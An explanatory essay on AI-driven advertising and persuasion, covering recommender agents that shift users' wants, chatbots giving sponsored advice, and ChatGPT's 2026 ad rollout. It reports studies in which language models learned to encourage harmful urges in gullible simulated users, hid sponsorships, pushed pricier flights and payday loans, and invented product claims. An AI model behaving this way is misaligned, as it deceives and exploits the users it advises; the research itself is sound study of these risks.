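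Originally, neither the user nor the platform knows which products are glossy, meaning that they look better to her than they are. The platform offers the product she trusts most until bad news arrives, then moves on to the next. With enough data about similar people, the platform can tell which products are glossy, but it still doesn't know for certain which of the others are good.

Suppose a good product is worth a dollar to the user and a bad one nothing. She thinks that products A and B each have a 50% chance of being good, and 40% of bad products are glossy. The platform can charge her 50 cents for either, since that is what she expects it to be worth. If the platform sees that A is glossy, it knows that A is bad, because only bad products are. If B isn't glossy, the chance that B is good rises to

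0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%.

At the start, she would therefore lose 50 cents each time she bought A and gain an average of 12.5 cents each time she bought B.

The platform's choice between A and B depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it lasts for years, A produces no bad news, her trust grows, and the platform can raise the price. B has a 37.5% chance of being bad, and if it is, she may find out soon. So the platform earns more from A, even if she initially trusts it slightly less than B. If the gloss fades within days, A will soon disappoint her, and the platform earns more from B. More data about users therefore helps them when the gloss is brief and harms them when it lasts. In both cases the platform earns more than it did without the data.

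When gloss is long-lasting, a wider choice of products makes the problem worse, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy product to exploit. In the example, each product has a 20% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 36% with two products and 89% with ten.

These results depend on the user not realising what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any offer other than the product she trusted most as a sign of manipulation, and the platform couldn't use its advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues think that most people don't understand how much platforms know. A journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same three results about brief gloss, lasting gloss and the number of products. Both versions give proofs about a model, and neither measures how long the gloss on real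 products lasts. The loan with low payments for its first six months would be a glossy product, and a dull film with an exciting trailer would be glossy for about an hour.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulations can show whether an agent finds such strategies by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models of that time to earn approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and decided when to give the chatbot a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback.

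In one setting, users told the chatbot about urges to do things such as use drugs or steal. The researchers described 98% of the users as independent and made them give sensible feedback. They described the other 2% as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% while giving everyone else proper advice. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

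This chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Another setting, in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, came closer to a preference shift. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues had designed the simulation so that these users had a pleasant experience, which they call unrealistic. They tested no real users. They also tried training the models over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase noticeably, so the study provides little evidence about long-term planning.

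Evidence from deployed systems is thinner still. Google's work on ads blindness shows that operators change the people who see their ads, and ShareChat's system exploited users who were already about to leave. Neither case shows an agent that learned to change people's wants for profit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reported that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Facebook's ad-free group would be a good place to look, but the published study didn't examine changes in wants.

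### Making the agent short-sighted

The simplest remedy is to make the agent consider only the current session, so that it never chooses X. But such a short-sighted agent also ignores harm that appears later. It would show the misleading ad from the previous section, which earns more than the honest one at first but makes the user less willing to click. Carroll and his co-authors reported in 2024 that YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid clickbait. The chatbot that encouraged gullible users was also short-sighted, since it needed only one reply to win approval.

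It is also hard to be sure that an agent is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own earlier choices. Cooperating in one round lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

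The researchers then used a common technique that trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this technique, the learners often cooperated. None of them gave weight to future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate had collected the benefits by the time of selection, so they were more likely to be copied. Another standard method, which learns how much reward each action brings, failed even without selection, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it credited the current choice with a reward that came from the previous one.

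An operator does something similar when it runs twenty versions of an advertising agent for a month and keeps the one that earned the most. Suppose all twenty are short-sighted, but one shows X early because of an error in its estimates. After ten sessions, that version has earned 37 cents per user while the others have earned 20, so the operator rolls it out to everyone.

Krueger and colleagues proposed to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. An advertising company could likewise have a different version of the agent serve each user in every session. Moving the learners nearly eliminated cooperation in the simple games, except in some cases with few learners and frequent selection. It did not work well in a simulated news service where articles changed readers' interests, and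 where selecting the best learners had made those interests drift faster and further.

### Penalising preference shifts

An operator could instead let the agent plan ahead and penalize it for changing people. In the ten-session example, a penalty of more than 17 cents for getting the user hooked makes Y the better choice. But the operator has to detect the change, and predict it before deployment if possible.

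In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current wants from past choices and predicts the next choice. The researchers fed each predicted choice back into the model to simulate how wants would develop under a recommender that nobody had used yet. They compared the result with two ways wants might develop that they considered fairly safe. In one, wants stay as they were at the start. In the other, wants change as they would if the service showed random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

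The penalised system earned reward for choices that the user would also have valued with her starting wants and with the wants she would have developed under random items. The researchers tested it on simulated users whose wants they knew exactly:

| System | Value by current wants | By starting wants | By wants under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
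| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead moved nearly all users toward the same narrow set of wants, which made their choices easier to predict. Users engaged heavily with content that their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but an advertising company might disagree, because the penalized system got less engagement than the short-sighted one.

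A real operator can't observe what users want, so the researchers also tried training and evaluating systems with the predictive model alone. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. An agent could therefore do more harm than its operator's estimates suggest, even when those estimates rank the systems correctly. The researchers designed the simulated users so that a system could earn more by changing them, and they caution that real people are more complicated.

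For ads, the operator could use the holdout group as the baseline instead of the random items, because that group's wants develop without the ads. But neither baseline distinguishes good changes from bad ones. An ad for a language course that gets someone to study every evening would look much like the ad for the game. Someone would have to keep a list of changes that the agent may cause without penalty, and the operator has a financial interest in making that list long.

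### Limiting what the agent may learn

An operator or regulator could also keep information from the agent. In the model of glossy products, a platform that doesn't know which products are glossy can't push them on purpose, but it also can't steer users away from them. The user in the example avoids the 50-cent loss on A but misses the average gain of 12.5 cents on B. The restriction helps her if gloss lasts and hurts her if it fades quickly, so whoever imposes it needs to know which is more common among the products it covers.

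Withholding the fact that a user is vulnerable may not stop a chatbot from targeting them. When Williams and colleagues stopped telling the chatbot that certain users were gullible, it still learned to target them from other cues. A man who tells a chatbot about his debts, or clicks on casino ads at three in the morning, reveals his vulnerability even if his profile doesn't mention it.

Dai and Koh model rules that limit how finely sellers can target people and how much ads can raise what each person would pay. They find that well-chosen limits can leave consumers much better off than they would be without any ads, because the limits push prices down. A ban on targeting or a tax on advertising can reduce the harm but can't achieve that improvement. To choose the limits well, however, a regulator would have to know how demand for each product responds to ads. A ban on targeting would be much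 simpler to write and enforce.

### Does automated influence control people?

The woman who is hooked on the game plays because she wants to. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that causes such a want has taken control of her. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, draws on writers who think it often has to reconstruct what he calls the control argument. The argument is that persuasive design controls people's attention by using things that capture it automatically, in a way people can't stop, that it is harmful to keep losing control of one's attention, and that automated influence is therefore harmful.

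White rejects the argument on two grounds. First, it relies on a sharp division between attention that people direct and attention that a stimulus captures. Recent psychology has blurred that division, because past rewards, emotions and motives also affect what people notice. Someone who looks up at every notification may do so because notifications have often been rewarding, not because the sound leaves her no choice. Second, targeted ads mostly fail, for which White cites Tim Hwang's 2020 work on online advertising. Hwang points to fraudulent and accidental clicks and to studies that found little or no effect on the vast majority of users.

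He also sees a tension in the argument. Its defenders often want to judge how people spend their attention, but if people can't control it, there is nothing to judge them for.

In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) find the evidence on effectiveness more mixed. In one experiment they describe, which reached over 3.5 million people, ads matched to viewers' psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. Fewer than 1% of viewers bought anything, which seems to support White, though half a percent of 3.5 million would still be 17,500 people.

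Susser and Grimaldi argue that many ethical concerns about influence don't depend on whether it works. People influence one another constantly, so it matters how a technology influences them and whose interests it serves. A highly effective reminder to take one's medicine may be fine. A company that tracks a man's gambling losses to time its casino ads invades his privacy even if he never clicks on one.

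White locates the harm of automated influence in what it does to people's values and motives, adapting the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". He expects these systems, as they improve, to make people more likely to attend to what a company wants them to, without literally controlling anyone. This describes the hooked user better than the control argument does. No one overrides her decision to play, and she might pass any test of self-control, but she now cares about the daily reward and less about other things.

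A defender of the control argument could reply that this is still control, exercised one step earlier, because the far-sighted agent picked X for the person she would become. It is unclear whether that counts as control when the agent has no aim beyond a higher total and the people who built it never thought of her. On White's account, an operator that wants to find the harm would learn little from measuring how long an ad holds someone's gaze, and more from asking people what they care about after a year of ads and asking a holdout group the same questions.

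## Advertising inside a language model's advice

In the designs so far, advertisers mostly supply finished ads and the agent chooses among them. A chatbot can also write persuasive text as part of its advice. Advice that favours a product because its seller has paid is called a sponsored recommendation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy for his bad knees, and a shoe company has paid to be favoured. The chatbot can put that company's shoe first, explain at length how its cushioning would help his knees, mention that a rival shoe "can run narrow", and leave out the price. Every sentence may be true, and nothing shows the man which parts are advertising.

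Writing each ad for one person also makes it harder to test. An operator can show the same banner to 157,000 people and compare them with a holdout group, but a chatbot may never write the same recommendation twice. The operator has to test the instruction that produces the messages, for instance by giving half of its users a chatbot without sponsors.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared such instructions in January and February 2026. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who often read e-books to choose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

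| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

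About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Putting those books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. The results did not differ significantly among the five models.

The persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the unsponsored ones, to which they added caveats. They rarely made up facts. Conversations with more caveats and flatter descriptions of the unsponsored books were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. The study didn't control these techniques, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a filter that checks only the claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the persuasion, which comes from how the chatbot describes the other products.

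The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. The labelled group also took part in a separate study, at least two weeks after the unlabelled group. More than half of the people who had been warned still chose a sponsored book.

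The experiment provides less evidence about whether steering hurt anyone. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, but most people in every group preferred the dollar. The catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so even a randomly sponsored book was probably decent. In the market, sponsorship goes to the highest bidder, who may be the seller with the largest profit on each sale. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by about 1 in the search group.

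### Ads that readers don't notice

Only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 15% did when it hid its purpose. This weakens the argument that long-run profit protects users, because people can't leave a service over steering they haven't noticed.

Users' ratings may even favour ads that are harder to notice. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) created versions of 258 conversations with a short ad before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time, with the ad either blended into the text or marked as sponsored, and made 18,576 judgements. They tended to like the answer less when the ad was easier to notice. Labelling the ad shifted their preference toward ads at the end. An operator that adjusted its chatbot to get the best ratings would therefore have a reason to make ads less visible,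 which would leave users worse informed. The study compared ad positions, so it doesn't show how people would have rated an answer with no ad.

Ai and colleagues also asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict these judgements. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their choices when the two versions swapped places. A much smaller model trained on the human judgements did better than all eight. Scores could be similarly unreliable in designs like the food-court chatbot described earlier, in which a language model awards the points for user satisfaction.

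### Persuasion by volume

Some of the best evidence on why chatbots persuade so well comes from politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either a person or an AI system such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations.

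The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the same AI, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

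The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it lost its advantage and did as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

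If most of the advantage comes from giving more facts, much of this persuasion works by informing people, which the earlier definition of manipulation doesn't cover. But the persuader still chooses the facts. A shopper who reads 300 true words about one shoe and 30 about another is badly informed about the choice. An operator could require the chatbot to give each product roughly equal space, or limit how much it writes about a sponsored one. None of these studies tested whether either rule protects shoppers, and people may respond differently to claims about shoes than to claims about policy.

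### Seven conflicts of interest

In the book experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when the operator only suggests favouring a sponsor. They tested 23 models from seven families, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. There, they asked the models to give priority to a few sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them.

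The researchers drew up seven kinds of conflict between the user and the company, based partly on American advertising law and partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. Grice held that people trying to cooperate say what is true, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the other person needs. A chatbot that leaves out the price breaks the rule about giving enough information, even if it says nothing false.

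The table gives results for four models released in late 2025 by xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The figures are averages where the researchers tested several conditions.

| Conflict tested | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a sponsored flight at about twice the price | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brings up a sponsored flight when the user has asked to book another | 100% | 88% | 80% | 74% |
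| Then describes the sponsored flight more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Then hides that it is sponsored | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |
| Then hides its price | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Promotes a paid study service although it can solve the problem itself | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Recommends a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | at least 60% | 71% | at least 60% | 0–1% |

In the first test, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. In the second test, the researchers found no false statements about either flight, and most of the recent models gave the price. Mainly older models hid it, such as GPT-3.5 (92% of cases), though Qwen 3 Next also did so in 24% of cases. Models hid the sponsorship much more often, in 65% of cases on average.

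The ranking of the models changes from one conflict to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the payday lender or talked up the sponsored flight, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. (The paper is inconsistent about how often Claude mentioned the flight, giving 74% in the detailed results but rates between 28% and 50% in the text.) GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service but usually recommended the lender. Someone who tested a model on only one of these conflicts could easily misjudge how it handles the others.

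### Different advice for rich and poor

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's occupation and circumstances, which hinted at how wealthy the person was. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of well-off users. The paper gives the model's rate for poor users as 0% in one place and 27% in another, but only 0% fits its overall average of 37%.

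When models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate at which they recommended the expensive flight to well-off users rose by about 17 percentage points. The rate for poor users fell by 9 points on average, though that drop could be due to chance. In the second test, some models treated poor users worse. When Llama 4 Maverick reasoned first, it brought up the sponsored flight with 53% of poor users and 31% of well-off ones.

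Arguably, models should protect poor users first, because a few hundred dollars matter more to them. Recommending the more expensive flight to a rich traveller is still unjustified, because they also get nothing for the extra money. The models didn't reliably protect poor users either, and recommended the more expensive flight 31.5% of the time on average even when the researchers told them that the user couldn't afford either one.

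### Repeating the test on other models

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the unsponsored one cost $500 to $700.

The main result held. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models recommended it in 53%. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off.

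Some details did not replicate. When the user had asked to book another flight, GPT-3.5 brought up the sponsored alternative in 73% to 86% of cases in the original, but in only 11% in the reproduction. The rates also depend heavily on the language model that classifies the replies. For the same 1,000 replies from the open models, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and the smaller GPT-4o mini counted 71%. In an early attempt, the classifying model could see the chatbots' private reasoning and treated the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. As a result, the measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, which was far too low.

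Maier and colleagues also emphasise that a baseline they estimated for GPT-3.5, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86, but the two numbers may not be comparable. The 0.81 is a log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a sponsored recommendation) and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original baselines for all models lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities.

The payday-loan test counted a reply as promoting a lender if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also count. By this measure, the OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers checked 30 replies from the two keyword-based tests and estimated the error rate at under 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if all 30 replies were counted correctly, the true error rate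 could be as high as 10%. The reproduction also left out Claude, the only model that had refused to promote the lenders.

None of these tests of sponsored advice covers a model released after April 2026, so the rates may not describe the chatbots people use now.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tried four short additions to the user's request:

| Addition to the request | Sponsored, ten open models | Sponsored, two OpenAI models |
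|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone cut the rate of sponsored choices on the open models to 2.4%, so it probably accounts for most of the effect. The table may also help, because GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 13% of trials when told only to pick the cheapest, but never when it had to make a table first.

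Users' requests also lowered the sponsored rate more than a well-meaning operator's instructions did. When the researchers changed the operator's instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26%.

The remedy has limits even if it works on newer models. The user has to suspect a problem and know what to ask. "Cheapest acceptable" is a good rule for choosing between two similar flights, but a man choosing shoes for bad knees can't rank them by a single number. A table helps only if the chatbot fills it in accurately and includes the alternatives. A man in debt who asks a chatbot how to get through the month may not be comparing products.

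### Measuring what a commission changes

An operator's usual tests won't show whether its assistant steers people. A travel company typically gives two random groups different versions of the assistant and compares how many people book. Suppose one version raises bookings from 20 to 23 per hundred travellers. The three additional travellers may have found a hotel that suits them, or the assistant may have talked them into one that doesn't. The test also misses steering that leaves the number of bookings unchanged, such as when an assistant moves ten travellers from a hotel that pays 10% commission to a worse one that pays 20%.

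Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes keeping the traveller and the trip fixed and changing only the message. A language model that has instructions to maximise commission writes a recommendation for a trip. A plain template gives the same trip's price, commission rate and extras. Another language model, which plays the traveller, reads each message and rates how well the trip fits, how far it trusts the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels. A fixed rule then turns the ratings into a decision. The traveller books if

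value − price + effect of the message ≥ the traveller's threshold,

where the effect of the message is

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency),

and can't exceed 5% of the budget in either direction.

Suppose a traveller has a budget of $2,000 and books only if a trip seems worth at least $100 more than it costs. The trip on offer is worth $80 more. If the sales message gets a fit rating of 0.6 and the plain one 0.1, and all other ratings are zero, the messages add $36 and $6 to that $80. The traveller books after the sales message, at $116, but not after the plain one, at $86, which the method counts as steering.

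Liu tested 143 pairs of messages in which the decision was close. With Qwen2.5-14B as the traveller, the sales message changed 12 decisions to a booking and one the other way, a net effect of 7.7 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but a larger sample gave a statistically significant effect of 3.0 points.

These figures apply only to close decisions. If one decision in five is close and the message never changes the rest, the 7.7-point difference amounts to about 1.5 bookings per hundred travellers. The travellers were simulated, and the value of each trip to them was known, whereas a real operator would have to estimate it.

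Another problem with the comparison is that the sales message is a written recommendation and the template is a list of facts, so they differ in more than purpose. Even an assistant instructed to serve only travellers' interests would sound warmer than a price and a commission rate. Liu designed instructions for such an assistant but didn't use them in this comparison. Comparing that assistant with the one that maximises commission would show more clearly what the commission changes. A travel company could run this comparison with real travellers by assigning the two sets of instructions at random and asking people after the trip whether they would choose it again.

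### Training on what sells

Operators can also train a model to sell, and it may then learn tactics nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, who each chose between two pitches for the same product. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, each model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

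The summary of the paper reports that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods:

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
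| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The "sales" are simulated customers' choices between two pitches. The 14% rise in deception is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The researchers tested about a thousand products, so a difference this small could be due to chance. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose more while the share of contests won barely changed, so deception doesn't seem to have sold the products.

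The study is more convincing about how false claims arise. One product was a case for a watch, and its description didn't give the material. The untrained model didn't mention the material either. After training on preferred pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it invented "soft and flexible silicone". Nobody had rewarded the model for lying, but the customers had no way to check its claims. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. In related experiments with social media posts, training for popularity raised disinformation sharply in Qwen but lowered it in Llama, so the side effects are hard to predict.

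*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write ad text using the results of real ads. Meta first trained a reward model to score text by how well it is likely to perform, then trained AdLlama to write text that scores highly. To make such a model take users into account, an operator could add the estimated effect on their well-being, weighted by λ, to the score. But training the model on these estimates would bring back the optimiser's curse.

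### Misaligned or obedient?

A booking site's chatbot that favours sponsors is following its operator's instructions, much like a shop assistant told to push a brand. On this view, anyone who objects should complain to the company. Customers expect a shop to promote its own stock. Developers also have a reason to make their models follow operators' instructions, because few businesses would build on a model if they couldn't control which products it promoted.

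When a model puts the user first, Wu and colleagues call it "moral override". They argue that alignment methods designed for a single principal can fail when a model serves several parties with different interests. A man who asks a chatbot about his knees probably thinks it is advising him, and he may have told it things he wouldn't tell a salesman.

Both descriptions can be true, since a model can be aligned with its operator and misaligned with its user. But following the operator's instructions doesn't explain everything the models did. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials, a higher rate than without that instruction. In the loan test, the instructions were to promote the lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". A model that recommended a payday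 loan to someone already in financial trouble had either misapplied that condition or failed to apply it.

The operator's profit doesn't seem to have driven the models' recommendations either. In the reproduction, the sponsored flight cost the user about $750 more, and the operator would earn about $13.50 from it at a 1% commission or $270 at 20%. If the flights are otherwise equally good and the cheaper one earns no commission, an agent that weighed the payment against λ times the harm to the user would choose the sponsored flight only if λ was below 0.018 at 1% or 0.36 at 20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it to users with $50,000 in 78% of trials at 1% and 82% at 20%. It seems to have followed the request to favour sponsors largely regardless of how much the company would earn.

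This affects who has to fix the problem. If a chatbot steers people because its operator told it to, as in the book experiment, the operator can change the instruction, or a regulator can forbid it. An instruction to mention a sponsor openly is fairly easy to defend, while one to hide the sponsorship may break laws against deceptive advertising. If a model conceals a sponsorship when the operator asked only for priority, or keeps promoting sponsors after the operator told it to serve the customer, the developer has to change how the model is trained.

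A developer can also train a model to refuse some instructions, which works like a hard limit inside the model. Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour in the loan test shows that this is possible. But the developer would then be deciding for operators and users which products a chatbot may promote. If rules kept paid content out of the answer, the model would have fewer of these decisions to make.

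## Keeping advertisements apart from the assistant's answers

An operator can try to keep advertisers from influencing a chatbot's advice by using two separate systems. When a man with bad knees asks which running shoes to buy, the first system writes the answer without any information about who advertises. Only the second system handles advertisers' bids. It picks an ad, labels it and places it below the answer. If this works, a shoe company can buy the ad space but can't pay for a better description of its shoe in the answer, and the man can tell the advice from the ad.

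OpenAI chose to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

### What passes between the two systems

The ad system still needs information about the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system used the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and the user's responses to earlier ads in the first test. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see anyone's chats or personal details.

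The ad system then runs an auction. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers pay per thousand displays or per click, and OpenAI weights their bids by relevance and charges the winner just enough to win. If OpenAI multiplies bids by relevance, as in the design by Xu and colleagues, a phone game with a relevance of 0.2 beats a shoe shop with a relevance of 0.9 if it bids more than 4.5 times as much.

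OpenAI can also receive information about purchases. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, a post by Evertune, which tracks brands in chatbots, reports that OpenAI has added a "pixel" and other tools for measuring sales. A pixel is code on the advertiser's website that usually sends back data on what visitors do there. The same connection could also carry data on returned products, which would help OpenAI judge a little better whether a purchase was good for the buyer.

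Ads can also affect later answers if the user brings them into the conversation. ChatGPT's "Ask ChatGPT" feature lets users ask questions about an ad. OpenAI says on a help page that ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has turned on the chat history setting. Suppose a user asks about an advertised shoe on Monday and requests a packing list for a walking holiday on Friday. The assistant may then suggest packing that shoe. The advertiser didn't pay for the suggestion, but the shoe probably wouldn't have come up without the ad.

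### Advertising in ChatGPT during 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" for the company (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. The test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools have no ads. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages per day.

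OpenAI planned to put the ads at the bottom of answers, label them as sponsored and separate them visually from the text. It excluded users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18. It also planned not to show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health or politics. Users could dismiss an ad, find out why they saw it, delete their ad data and switch off personalisation.

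In March, OpenAI announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It said the US test had shown "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Neither result shows whether the answers stayed independent of the ads. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them, so their trust probably wouldn't have fallen either.

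In May, OpenAI said it would expand ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Evertune reported in August that the company had just extended them to 31 European countries and would introduce them in India. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on 31 August, described stricter rules on data. By default, the ad system uses only the current topic, the user's general location and the device type. It uses earlier activity only if the user agrees to personalised ads. Pogorelec names no countries, but the timing suggests that these rules came with the European launch. In the first US test, personalisation was on unless the user switched it off.

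How often people see ads depends heavily on what they ask. SE Ranking, Deda's marketing software company, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found ads on about a quarter of them. About one in seven of those ads was for the wrong topic. Because the prompts were all commercial, ads probably appear much less often across all conversations.

### How the rules on health and finance changed

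OpenAI has to decide which companies may advertise and which conversations may carry ads. During 2026 it became more permissive about the companies. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. In one of these changes, on 15 July, OpenAI clarified which health and financial services could qualify and where they could advertise. TechWyse, a marketing agency, reports in *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* that OpenAI approves such advertisers case by case and may require extra verification or a manual review. Legal services remained banned.

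The restrictions on where ads appear also seem to have narrowed slightly. In January and February, OpenAI excluded "health", but its help page now excludes "personal health", along with mental health and politics. Read literally, the new wording would allow an insurer's ad below a general question about how health insurance works, but not below a question from someone who has just found a lump. TechWyse reports that approved finance ads must not appear in sensitive conversations about a user's own money. OpenAI still doesn't accept political ads.

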